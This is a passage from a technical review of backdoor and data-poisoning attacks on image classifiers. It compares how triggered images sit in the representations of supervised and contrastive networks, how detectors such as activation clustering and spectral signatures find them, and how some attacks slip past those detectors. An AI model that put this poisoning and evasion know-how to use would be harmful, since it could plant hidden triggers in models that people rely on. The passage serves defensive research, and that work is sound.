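Attacks with similar loss curves may also differ in how the network processes their images. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracked six attacks using mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another. During training, it changed differently for poisoned and clean images, and from one attack to another, in ways that existing measures had missed. However, mutual information summarizes a whole layer, and two layers can have the same amount of it while containing different features.

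## Where triggered images lie in a trained model's representation

A network's activations can show whether it represents a triggered dog as a cat, which a loss curve cannot. In the earlier three-activation example, a triggered dog lay either at (1, 0, 1), near the ordinary dogs, or at (0, 1, 0), the same point as the cats. In measurements on real networks, triggered images mostly fall between these extremes, and their position changes from layer to layer.

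### Two groups under one label

Much of the early evidence comes from two 2018 methods for finding poisoned training images. Neither could work if the network represented dog images with the trigger exactly as it represents cat images, so the methods also test for that overlap.

Chen and colleagues call their method activation clustering. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
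2. Pass every training image through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take the images of one label at a time and compress each activation vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.
4. Split the images of that label into two groups with k-means, which places two centres so that images lie as close as possible to the nearer one.

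Because k-means produces two groups even when the data is clean, the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new network without one of the groups and see how it classified the images in that group. For the digits 0 to 5, the new network classified 90% to 98% of the suspicious images as their source class.

On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method put 99.97% of the images in the correct group. The same procedure grouped only 58.6% correctly when applied to raw pixels, so most of the separation arose during training. The method made no errors on American traffic signs, where a sticky note caused stop signs to be classified as speed limit signs, or on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end.

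Clustering can separate poisoned images from genuine ones perfectly even when the two groups are close together. Chen and colleagues also calculated a silhouette score, which compares each image's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 0 means the groups are barely apart, and a score near 1 means they are compact and distant. Clustering identified every poisoned image in the class of warning signs, yet the class scored 0.09 both with and without those images. Relative to their spread, the poisoned and genuine signs were no further apart than two arbitrary halves of the clean class.

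### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a single direction instead of two groups. For each label, they average the representations and subtract that average r̄ from each one. They then use a singular value decomposition to find v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most. The outlier score of image i is

score(i) = ((r_i − r̄) · v)².

They remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as they expect to be poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

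A small poisoned group can determine v because it adds variance along the line between the two groups. If a share ε of the images with one label is poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the average poisoned and average genuine representation, the covariance for that label is

Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_genuine + ε Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² in the direction of Δ. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500 labeled "cat", ε is 1/11. If neither group has a variance above 1 in any direction, a gap of 5 adds about 2.1, enough to make that direction stand out. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely if

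|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For 500 images this means a gap of 8.1 standard deviations, and for 250 images a gap of 11.2. Rarer poisoned images have to lie further away before the theorem guarantees their detection.

The gaps in real networks were smaller than that. On CIFAR-10, adding poisoned aeroplanes to the "bird" label moved its average representation by 6.2. If there were 500 of them, as in the paper's plots, their average was about 68 from that of the genuine birds, or 11 times the shift. The birds' largest singular value was 1,194, which implies a standard deviation of about 17, so the gap was roughly 4 standard deviations. The same calculation for cars labeled "cat" gives about 5.6 standard deviations.

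The method still worked in the study's main experiments, which used residual networks. When 500 images were poisoned, at most 7 remained after one round of removal. When 250 were poisoned, the worst result was 57 remaining, in an attack that had succeeded only 74% of the time. In the 250-image attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time, at most one poisoned image remained. The separation therefore seems to grow as the network learns the trigger, which fits the earlier argument by Tran and colleagues that training amplifies it.

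Tran and colleagues tested whether any label that covers two kinds of picture would produce two groups. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added poisoned cars to it. Their method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs, so the cars stood out from the pets more than cats and dogs did from each other. Chen and colleagues got a similar result after merging the digits 7, 8 and 9. They point out that training never required the network to distinguish these digits. Nor did it require the network to distinguish triggered 6s from genuine 7s, since both had the same label. But the network did have to recognise ordinary 6s, and that ability can affect how it represents the triggered ones.

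### How much of the source content remains

In a three-dimensional plot by Chen and colleagues, triggered 4s, 5s and 6s lay together and close to ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. This arrangement resembles that of the network that puts a triggered dog at (1, 0, 1). But their main digit experiments required the network to preserve information about the original digit, because the same trigger changed the label of a 3 to 4 and the label of a 4 to 5.

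Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, examined the more common case in which one trigger leads to one target class, using GTSRB, a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs. Before poisoning, triggered signs from two source classes formed clearly different groups. In the backdoored network, the two groups partly merged, but both stayed apart from genuine signs of the target class. The trigger had replaced some of what distinguished the two source classes.

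They also tested the trigger-alone version of the account by putting the trigger on random images that belonged to no class and counting how many the network assigned to the target class. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Source classes | Poisoned images | Success on source classes | Success on all classes | Success on trigger-only images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.6 | 54.6 | 98.7 |
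| 1 | 2,000 | 99.6 | 67.1 | 100 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 100 |

Trigger-only images activated the backdoor almost every time, even when all the poisoned images came from one class. This suggests that the network did not need the source content.

Content still mattered, because when the poisoned images came from one source class, the trigger failed on almost half of all signs. The model may be adding up evidence from the trigger and from the rest of the image, which would explain both results. Training made the trigger strong enough to outweigh the content of one class, but that may not be strong enough for the other 41. An image without any sign has no such content to outweigh. Using ten times as many poisoned images from the same class helped much less than drawing them from ten classes, which fits the idea that the trigger has to outweigh each kind of content separately.

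### Identity and variation

The main purpose of *Demon in the Variant* was to detect backdoors that clustering misses. Tang and colleagues write the representation of an image from class t as

r = μ_t + e.

The identity component μ_t is the same for every image in the class. The variation component e covers whatever differs between images, such as pose and expression in photographs of faces, or lighting on road signs. Variation is assumed to have the same distribution in every class because, for example, different people smile in much the same way. A poisoned target class should then contain two identities, one for genuine images and one for triggered ones, with the same variation around each.

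Their method estimates the covariance S of the variation from a small set of trusted images. For each class it starts with a random division into two groups, computes their means μ₁ and μ₂, projects every image onto the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) and reassigns it to the group it fits better. It repeats this until the groups stop changing, and then measures how much better two identities fit than one:

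J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j) ].

Here μ is the single identity and μ_j is the mean of the group containing the image. Since two means nearly always fit better than one, the method flags a class only if its J is far above the other classes' values.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ measures each difference relative to the ordinary variation in its direction. Suppose signs vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis, because of lighting, and 0.2 along another. If the triggered group differs from the genuine one by 2 on the lighting axis and by 1 on the other, the gaps are 0.2 and 5 standard deviations. This method would therefore find the trigger, whereas one that looks for the largest unscaled distances would mostly pick up differences in lighting.

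The division into two identities is an approximation. If triggered images kept all their source content, poisoned images from nine classes would have nine identities, not one. The two-identity model suits attacks in which the trigger overwrites most of the source content or all poisoned images come from a single source class.

### Backdoors that work on one source class only

Tang and colleagues also studied source-specific backdoors, in which the trigger is meant to work only on images from one class. The training data include triggered images from other classes with their correct labels, so the network can fit all the labels only if the trigger's effect depends on the image's content. These backdoors are therefore a better test than ordinary ones of whether the trigger and source content act jointly.

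Networks learned to respond to the trigger mainly on images from the source class. In one set of runs, they classified 98% of triggered source-class images as the target class, but only 4.7% of triggered images from other classes. In a plot of the representations' first two principal components, the two directions of greatest variance, triggered images overlapped with genuine images of the target class.

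Activation clustering did much worse on networks with source-specific backdoors. At a setting that caught 95% of the poisoned GTSRB classes, it wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, compared with none for ordinary backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from zero to 21.1%. On the same networks, the identity-and-variation method wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean GTSRB classes and none in CIFAR-10. The representations of triggered and clean images therefore still differed, although the plot and simple clustering no longer revealed the difference.

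A source-specific backdoor might seem to prove that the network has learned the combination of dog and square as evidence for "cat". A plain sum can do the same job if the square also counts against "dog". Let the square add 5 points to "cat" and take 5 from "dog":

| Image | Dog score | Cat score | Horse score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 2 | 2 | dog |
| Dog with square | 5 | 7 | 2 | cat |
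| Horse | 2 | 2 | 10 | horse |
| Horse with square | −3 | 7 | 10 | horse |

The square makes the same contribution in both triggered rows, but only the dog changes class. Images containing only the trigger could help distinguish this additive effect from a rule that requires both the square and dog content. The additive effect would still push an image without any animal towards "cat", while the rule would not.

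### From layer to layer

Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer because it gave the best detection on MNIST. That choice does not suit every network. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, followed images through all the layers under six attacks. At each layer, they averaged the representations of some genuine target-class images to get a centre m, and measured how closely other images pointed in the same direction:

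cosine similarity = (r · m) / (|r| |m|).

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The comparison covered only images that the network assigned to the target class.

Genuine target images moved towards the centre early in the second half of the network, while triggered images stayed far from it until later layers. With the BadNets patch on traffic signs, the two groups were similar by the last feature layer, just before the read-out.

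Detection rates were also higher at the layers where the gap was widest. When Jebreel and colleagues ran activation clustering on the BadNets traffic-sign images, it caught 0.3% of them at the last feature layer and 96.3% at the layers with the widest gap, where the false-positive rate was also slightly lower. The same change raised the detection rate of Tang and colleagues' method from 46% to 86%. So even an ordinary patch attack can evade clustering at the layer that most defences examine.

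Their own detector flags an image whose similarity to the centre is unusually low. Applied to one layer at a time in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it caught these percentages of triggered images:

| Layer | WaNet (warping) | Input-aware (pattern varies by image) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
| 7 | 68.8 | 88.8 |
| 8 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| 9 | 59.8 | 99.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Layer 10 is probably the read-out, since a network of this design has eight blocks between its first layer and its read-out. Near-zero rates are unsurprising there, because triggered and genuine images receive the same answer and so should agree at the read-out. Layer 9 is more informative. By that layer, many warped images had come close to the target centre, while nearly all the images with varying patterns remained distinguishable.

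Triggered images move towards the target centre late in these networks, so the later layers seem to convert a detected trigger partly into features of the target class, leaving less of this conversion to the read-out. This differs from the two-feature model, in which the trigger feature stays fixed until the read-out uses it. The measurements compare triggered images only with the target centre, so they do not show what happens to the source features along the way.

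### Distances in a CIFAR-10 network

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) reports on a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned with an L-shaped mark. The target was class 0, aeroplanes. For each of the ten classes, Granziol measured the distance between the class's average representation in the layer just before the read-out and the average for ordinary aeroplanes. The spread in the table is the typical distance of an image from the average of its own group.

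| Class | Distance when clean | Distance when triggered | Spread when clean | Spread when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, aeroplanes (target) | 0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1, cars | 5.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4, deer | 5.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 9, lorries | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The other six classes followed the same pattern. The averages for their clean images lay between 5.1 and 6.2 from the target centre, and those for their triggered images lay between 1.1 and 1.6.

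The trigger moved the cars' average position from 5.9 to 1.6 away from the centre of the target class, aeroplanes, a shift of at least 4.3. Triggered cars were therefore much closer to ordinary aeroplanes than to ordinary cars, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found with digits. The two experiments used different networks, datasets and attacks, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

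The trigger seems to have drawn all ten classes into a small region beside the ordinary aeroplanes. The best evidence is the triggered aeroplanes, which already belonged to the target class but ended up 1.9 away from the ordinary ones, slightly further than any other triggered class. If the trigger simply produced aeroplane features, it should have had little effect on pictures that already had them.

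These figures are also inconsistent with the simplest additive model, in which the square adds the same vector d to every picture. Adding one vector to both cars and aeroplanes would leave their averages 5.9 apart, but after triggering they were at most 1.6 + 1.9 = 3.5 apart. The trigger moved the average by at least 4.3 for cars but only 1.9 for aeroplanes, so a backdoor direction averaged over all classes would hide large differences between them. These results come from one network and one kind of trigger, and the distances are between averages, not individual images.

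### Close to the target class and still separate

A triggered group can be close to the target class and still form its own cluster. The triggered cars are close to the aeroplanes compared with the other classes, which are more than 5 units away. They still form a separate cluster because their distance from the aeroplanes is large relative to the scatter of images in the relevant direction.

The typical aeroplane lay 2.2 from the centre of its class, further than the average triggered car at 1.6. But genuine aeroplanes scatter in many directions, while triggered cars are all displaced in roughly the same one. If the layer has 64 activations and the aeroplanes scatter evenly across them, the standard deviation in any one direction is 2.2/√64, or about 0.28, so a displacement of 1.6 is almost 6 standard deviations. Real scatter is uneven, so the true figure could be larger or smaller. Even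 so, a clustering method could easily separate groups like these.

In the three-activation example, such a network might represent a dog with the square as (0.2, 0.9, 0.3). That point would be about 0.4 from an ordinary cat and about 1.2 from an ordinary dog. The last activation would still reveal the square, because it is zero for every ordinary cat.

### Neural collapse

Granziol attributes the closeness to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears when training continues after a network has fitted every training label. It has four parts:

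- Images of the same class converge on their class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two is −1/9.
- The read-out weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest.

If collapse were complete, every training image labeled "cat" would end up at the same point in the last layer, including the dogs with the square. Clustering in that layer could not separate those dogs from the real cats.

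In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) compared poisoned and clean training and concluded that triggers weaken neural collapse. Their results were clearest on traffic signs. They added the trigger to a share of the images in each non-target class and relabeled those images as the target class. The first row below gives the spread of images within their classes relative to the distances between class averages.

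| Measure on GTSRB | Clean | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative spread within classes | 0.16 | 1.35 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| Answers that differ from the nearest average | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.9% | 16.8% |

At the two higher poisoning rates, classes other than the target must also have changed, so the two groups under the target label cannot explain all of the results. The second measure averages the rate of disagreement over 43 classes. If that rate were 100% in the target class and zero in the others, the average would be only 2.3%.

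The target class was also very heavily poisoned. If the classes were equal in size, taking 5% of the images from each of 42 classes would leave about two thirds of the target class poisoned, and taking 20% would leave nearly nine tenths poisoned. The target class's average would then mostly reflect triggered images. In the running example, by comparison, about 9% of the images labeled "cat" are poisoned.

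On CIFAR-10, Gu, Javidi and colleagues found no significant difference in either of these two measures, but collapse weakened in other ways. The average and the read-out weights of the target class were shorter than those of other classes, and the read-out weights lined up less well with the averages as poisoning increased. They also report weaker collapse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but their figures there are mixed, with a relative spread of 0.89 without poisoning, 0.92 at 1% and 0.88 at 5%.

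Strong but incomplete collapse would account for Granziol's distances. The shared label would move the representations of triggered cars towards those of aeroplanes, but they would still retain some information about the trigger or the car.

### What plots and clusters can miss

Two-dimensional plots can hide differences between triggered and clean images. Granziol plotted the raw pixels of car images with and without the trigger along their first two principal components, and the groups were indistinguishable. Yet every triggered image contained the same L-shaped mark, which anyone could find by looking at the right pixels. The mark changed too little of the picture to affect the directions of greatest variance. This kind of projection can shrink distances but never lengthen them, so groups that are separate in the plot are also separate in the full space, but groups that overlap in the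 plot may be separate there too. The source-specific backdoors of Tang and colleagues are an example of this inside a network.

A separate cluster also does not show that the network uses whatever separates it; only an intervention can show that. Tang and colleagues note that networks represent variation such as pose even though it does not contribute directly to the classification. Similarly, if a layer had an activation for the square but the read-out gave that activation no weight, triggered images would still form a separate cluster, even though the square would not affect the classification.

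Closeness in the last layer has a similar weakness. Once the read-out weights line up with the class averages, an image can get a high "cat" score only if its representation points towards the cats. Finding triggered dogs near the cats then adds little to the fact that the network classifies them as cats. Distances in earlier layers are more informative because the network's answer determines them less directly.

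Qi and colleagues showed in 2022 that backdoor attacks can succeed without leaving poisoned and genuine images clearly separated in the network's representation. Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in normally trained models, which have no poisoned training images to cluster.

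## Supervised and contrastive training compared

In supervised training, the label can tie the trigger to the target class through the read-out, the representation or both. Contrastive learning uses no labels for most of the training. It trains an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a representation, on copies of unlabeled pictures that are randomly altered, typically by cropping, flipping or changing colours. Training draws the representations of two copies of the same picture together, and some methods also push those of different pictures apart.

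SimCLR, a widely used method of the second kind, has this loss for two copies x and x⁺ of one picture:

loss = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/t) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/t) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/t) ) ].

Here f(x) is the representation rescaled to length 1, the sum runs over copies x⁻ of other pictures, and the constant t controls how heavily the loss penalizes close mismatches. Once the encoder is trained, a small classifier learns to predict labels from its representations, using a modest number of labeled pictures.

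### What the read-out can learn from clean labels

In most contrastive attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to unlabeled pictures of the target class, and the read-out is later trained on clean labeled pictures, so the trigger is never paired with a label.

Suppose the encoder represents a dog with the square as (1, 0, 1), as in the earlier three-activation example. Each update to the read-out is a multiple of the representation, and the third activation is zero in every clean picture, so training on clean pictures never changes the third weight. If that weight starts near zero, the read-out still labels the picture "dog". For the attack to work, the square has to change the activations that are nonzero for ordinary dogs and cats.

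The representations of triggered inputs and ordinary target-class inputs still don't have to overlap completely. A triggered dog at (0.2, 0.9, 3) is far from every ordinary cat, but a read-out that ignores the third activation would classify it as a cat.

### Separate and mixed clusters

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) compares supervised and contrastive training using an attack called CTRL. The trigger was a faint repeating pattern across the whole image, and 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. A supervised network assigned every triggered test image to the target class, but in a two-dimensional plot of its representations, these images formed a cluster well apart from that class. In the plot for a contrastive encoder, SimCLR, the triggered images mixed with the target class.

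The poisoned pictures also differed, coming from all classes in the supervised run but only from the target class in the contrastive one. Taking them only from the target class could itself have drawn the triggered pictures towards that class. The plots also have the same weaknesses as other two-dimensional projections.

In a second test, which did not rely on plots, Li and colleagues took 1,000 triggered test pictures from all classes, found the 100 nearest altered copies of clean pictures for each, and counted how many showed the target class. As they strengthened the trigger in both training and testing, this share rose to 100% and then fell to zero. The attack success rate followed the same course with a delay, presumably because a picture can leave the neighbourhood of the target class and still be on its side of the decision boundary. In supervised training, the success rate stayed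 near 100%.

They explain the mixing with a small model in which a triggered cat has the representation (1 − α)c + αr, where c is the cat content, r is the trigger and α is the trigger's share. The similarity between two copies is then

(1 − α)² c·c⁺ + α² r·r⁺ + α(1 − α)(c·r⁺ + r·c⁺).

The last term grows as the trigger and the cat content point in more similar directions, so raising the similarity should draw them together.

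This argument has a gap because the formula doesn't rescale the mixture to length 1. If c and r are perpendicular and α is 0.5, the formula gives a similarity of 0.5, which training could raise. After rescaling, two identical mixtures have a similarity of 1 whatever the angle between c and r, so training can't raise it further. It can if the alterations change the proportions. For example, with a trigger share of 0.8 in one copy and 0.2 in the other, the rescaled similarity is 0.47, and training can raise it by turning r towards c.

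### Content ties and trigger ties

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that a contrastive encoder must learn both content and trigger features from the poisoned images. The content links those images to the target class, and the trigger links them to one another.

In the running example, the contrastive encoder places triggered cats near ordinary cats because they look like cats. The triggered cats' representations also have something in common because the pictures all contain the square. Adding the square to a picture of a dog then moves its representation towards the triggered cats, and so towards cats in general. In supervised training, by contrast, the label lets a network fit the poisoned pictures using the trigger alone.

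To test this, the researchers poisoned 1% of the training set in both supervised and contrastive training, using only target-class pictures except in one supervised attack whose trigger varied from picture to picture. This removes the main mismatch in the CTRL comparison.

They measured entanglement by counting neighbours. The pool contained 800 clean pictures from each class and 800 poisoned ones, which they treated as an extra class. For each of 1,000 other clean target-class pictures, they found the nearest neighbours in the pool and recorded each class's share. The poisoned pictures' share was about the same as that of any unrelated class in the supervised networks, but much higher in the contrastive encoders. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was about 31%, roughly equal to the target class's own share, as would be expected if poisoned and target-class pictures were thoroughly mixed.

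The pool probably included triggered pictures of classes other than the target, because the ratio at first rose with trigger strength. If all the poisoned pictures in the pool had shown the target class, the ratio would have been highest for the weakest triggers. It would also have meant little, since an encoder that ignored the trigger would still have placed those pictures near others of the target class.

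Differences in attack success don't explain the gap in entanglement either. On CIFAR-10, the whole-picture trigger succeeded 66.7% of the time in the supervised network and 61.5% of the time with BYOL, a contrastive method that does not push pictures apart, but only the BYOL encoder showed strong entanglement.

Li and colleagues also compared learning speed in the 2023 study. Following the method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, they selected the 1% of training pictures with the lowest loss. This caught 92.8% of the poisoned pictures in supervised training and 2.4% in contrastive training. They attribute the difference to the contrastive encoder learning content and trigger together. However, the contrastive loss measures how well the encoder matches copies of one picture and separates them from all other pictures. Poisoned pictures resemble one another, so their loss could stay high even after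 the encoder has learned the trigger.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues cut a contrastive encoder off at four depths and trained a classifier on each shortened version. From the shallowest to the deepest, attack success was 15%, 54%, 82% and 86%, while clean accuracy rose from 65% to 83%. They infer that the encoder extracts trigger and content features together. This is weak evidence that contrastive and supervised training differ, because there was no supervised network cut in the same way for comparison, and Jebreel and colleagues found that triggered images also approach the target class late in supervised networks.

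### What happens as the trigger gets stronger

The 2023 study also varied the strength of the whole-picture trigger and estimated the mutual information between a picture's representations with and without it. A low value means the triggered representation reveals little about the original picture.

In supervised training, attack success quickly reached about 100% and stayed there, while mutual information fell to its minimum. The trigger had apparently replaced most of the content. In the three-activation example, a triggered dog would be near (0, 0, 1), with neither dog nor cat features, and the read-out would link the trigger to "cat". This is a read-out association without representational overlap, but the dog features are lost, whereas the simple network keeps them intact. The mutual information estimate is rough because it uses only 2,000 pictures for a representation with hundreds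 of dimensions.

In contrastive training, attack success rose to 100% and then dropped quickly as mutual information gradually declined. Entanglement rose and fell similarly. According to Li and colleagues, a weak trigger doesn't link the poisoned images to each other strongly enough, while a very strong one obscures the content that links them to the target class.

Patches of different sizes gave a similar result. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, in percent.

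| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Individual figures are uncertain, since the same study reports 33.2% elsewhere for SimCLR with a 5-pixel-wide patch. But the collapse at large patch sizes is much bigger than that discrepancy.

If the patch had no effect on an encoder, about 10% of the pictures in a ten-class test set would still land in the target class, as they do with a one-pixel patch. With the largest patches, almost none do, so these patches must affect the encoder, but in a way that moves triggered pictures into other classes. This fits the idea of two separate ties. A patch 20 pixels wide covers 39% of the picture, so the poisoned training pictures still share the patch but show much less of the target class.

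The CTRL study is evidence that the problem arises during training. Li and colleagues kept the training trigger fixed and made the test trigger five times as strong, and the attack's success rate rose from 36% to 99%. However, they may not have tested triggers as strong as those at which the other attacks collapsed.

### Triggers that resemble the training alterations

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for ignoring the differences between altered copies of an image, so it may also learn to ignore a trigger that looks like one of those differences. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested three subtle triggers that work well in supervised training, including slight warping and a photo filter. All three were less effective against contrastive encoders.

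A proof covers the extreme case in which an encoder gives every altered copy of a picture the same representation and the trigger is one of the alterations. A dog with the trigger then has the same representation as any other altered copy of that dog, so any classifier that uses this representation must give both the same label.

Real encoders are less consistent, and SimCLR doesn't usually warp images during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that encoders become insensitive to a wider range of small changes than they saw in training. They base this on a classifier using SimCLR representations, which did poorly at distinguishing warped pictures from ordinary altered ones, and on a plot in which the two groups overlapped. But the attacker controlled the training in their contrastive attack and only poisoned the data in the supervised one, so the attack method may partly explain the difference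 in success.

Alterations can also erase a trigger. In the CTRL study, a patch in a fixed corner succeeded only about 11% of the time, close to chance, while a randomly placed patch succeeded 33% to 53% of the time. Cropping often removes the corner, as Turner and colleagues found in supervised training. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, found that blurring had a similar effect on the CTRL trigger. Removing blurring from the training alterations on CIFAR-10 raised the trigger's success rate from 11–22% to 40–81%, depending on the contrastive method.

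### Suppressing the original content

The content of the poisoned training pictures helps the attack because it shows the target class. At test time, the trigger appears on other content, such as a panda, which can hold the representation back. Chen and colleagues analyse this by splitting the representation of a triggered picture into two parts,

v = a·u + s,

where u is a unit vector pointing towards the target class and s is the remainder, at right angles to u. The cosine similarity between v and u is

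a / √(a² + |s|²).

If a is 0.5 and s has length 1, the similarity is 0.45. Shrinking s to length 0.25 raises the similarity to 0.89 without changing a. Chen and colleagues call the first part "alignment" and the shrinking of s "noise compression", and they argue that earlier poisoning attacks neglected noise compression.

For a single picture whose representation is rescaled to length 1, increasing a is the same as shrinking s, because a² + |s|² is fixed. The distinction still matters for a group of pictures, since s can vary from one triggered picture to another. Chen and colleagues found that this variation shrank when training directly paired triggered pictures of other classes with target-class pictures. The attack success rate on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, was 96% to 99%, compared with 34% to 70% for an attack that only placed patches on target-class pictures. But this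 pairing also increases alignment, so suppression may not account for the whole gain.

Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, studied models that sort pictures into groups without any labels. A second training objective, the grouping objective, teaches these models to assign altered copies of a picture to the same group. They propose that when a trigger survives the alterations, the encoder first learns it as a stable cue and the grouping objective then reinforces it.

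When 10% of a ten-class ImageNet subset was poisoned, with a different trigger for each class, clustering accuracy was 88.4% on clean pictures and 73.3% on pictures with another class's trigger. The same triggers lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by only half a point, so most of the drop came from what the poisoned model had learned. The attack again worked best with a middle patch size. Accuracy on triggered pictures was 82.9% with patches 40 pixels wide, 73.3% at 50 and 79.4% at 60.

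The results support a learned link between the trigger and the target class, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing their comparison of trigger types, that the results don't show how much each objective contributes. The contrastive objective pulls together copies of the same image, not different images that share a trigger. Images with the trigger can therefore become similar only indirectly, because the encoder uses the same feature for all of them.

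### Differences besides the labels

The 2023 comparison matched the poisoned data more closely than the CTRL study did, but it trained the supervised networks for 20 epochs and the contrastive encoders for 500. Li and colleagues chose these lengths to give similar clean accuracy. Granziol argues that neural collapse draws triggered images towards the target class. If so, the difference in training length could affect the results, because 20 epochs may be too few for the collapse to occur.

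The datasets also differ in how much of the target class a 1% poisoning rate covers, which is a tenth on CIFAR-10 but all 500 training pictures on CIFAR-100. A supervised network trained on CIFAR-100 could therefore rely on the trigger alone for the whole class, so CIFAR-10 offers the fairer comparison.

Chen and colleagues trained supervised and contrastive models on the same poisoned pictures, with patches on half of the target class. On ImageNet-100, the supervised model's attack success was 24.8%, below all four contrastive methods (34% to 70%). On CIFAR-10, it was 80.9%, above all four (40% to 69%). Neither kind of training is consistently more vulnerable. Comparing ordinary contrastive learning with supervised contrastive learning, which draws together pictures with the same label, would be a more direct test of what the labels do, because it would change their role while keeping a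 similar objective. Li and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

Even in contrastive encoders, triggered pictures do not mix completely with clean ones. The 2023 study found that they formed a much denser cluster than any clean class. A method that searched for dense groups found 99.6% of the poisoned training pictures without flagging any clean ones. The identity-and-variation method of Tang and colleagues, when it wrongly flagged 2% of clean pictures, caught 28% of pictures with the whole-picture trigger in the contrastive setting and 68% in the supervised one. For patch triggers, it caught 77% and 86%.

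Pruning offers evidence that does not depend on distances. When Li and colleagues removed the neurons least active on clean images, the supervised backdoor disappeared after about 240 had been removed, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, attack success and clean accuracy fell together, which suggests that the trigger relied on neurons needed for ordinary content. But another pruning method, which removed channels unusually sensitive to changes in their input, cut attack success in a contrastive encoder to 14.3% while clean accuracy stayed at 80.4%. Some of the channels the trigger relied on must therefore have been separable from the content features.

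## Interventions on backdoor directions in image models

Clusters and distances can reveal a difference between triggered and clean images, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers change part of a representation inside the network, keep everything else the same, and let the later layers compute a new output. Pruning does this one neuron at a time, but a trigger's effect may be spread over many neurons, so several recent studies change a whole direction instead.

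### Adding, subtracting and removing a direction

Let h(x) be a layer's representation of image x, and T(x) the same image with the trigger. The backdoor direction is

r = average of h(T(x)) − h(x), or d = r / |r| in normalised form.

The vector r keeps the average size of the trigger's effect, while d has length 1 and keeps only its direction.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network answers "dog" if the first is larger than the second and "cat" otherwise. The trigger changes the activations for one dog image from (4, 0) to (1, 3) and for another from (6, 1) to (3, 6). The changes are (−3, 3) and (−3, 5), and their mean, r, is (−3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives d = (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows r applied to a third dog image.

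| Image | Representation | First minus second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | (5, 0) | 5 | dog |
| Clean dog plus r | (2, 4) | −2 | cat |
| Triggered dog | (2.5, 4.5) | −2 | cat |
| Triggered dog minus r | (5.5, 0.5) | 5 | dog |

Adding r imitates the trigger, and subtracting r restores the answer "dog". The repaired representation is not exactly (5, 0), because the trigger's effect on this dog differs slightly from the average.

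A third intervention removes the direction altogether by replacing every representation z with

z − (d · z) d.

Removing d moves the triggered dog to (3.76, 2.82), which is classified as "dog" again, but it also weakens the classification of clean images. The clean dog's lead shrinks from 5 to 0.8. A clean cat at (−4, 0) moves to (−2.56, −1.92), which cuts its lead from 4 to 0.64. The leads shrink this much because d overlaps with the activation that separates dogs from cats.

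Adding a direction can show that it produces the target answer, but many other directions can do the same. Adding (−9, 0) to the clean dog gives exactly the representation of the ordinary cat, with no trigger involved. Removing a direction tests whether the backdoor depends on it. This test can mislead too, because a network that can no longer recognise cats will also stop classifying dogs as cats.

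### Removing the direction from vision transformers

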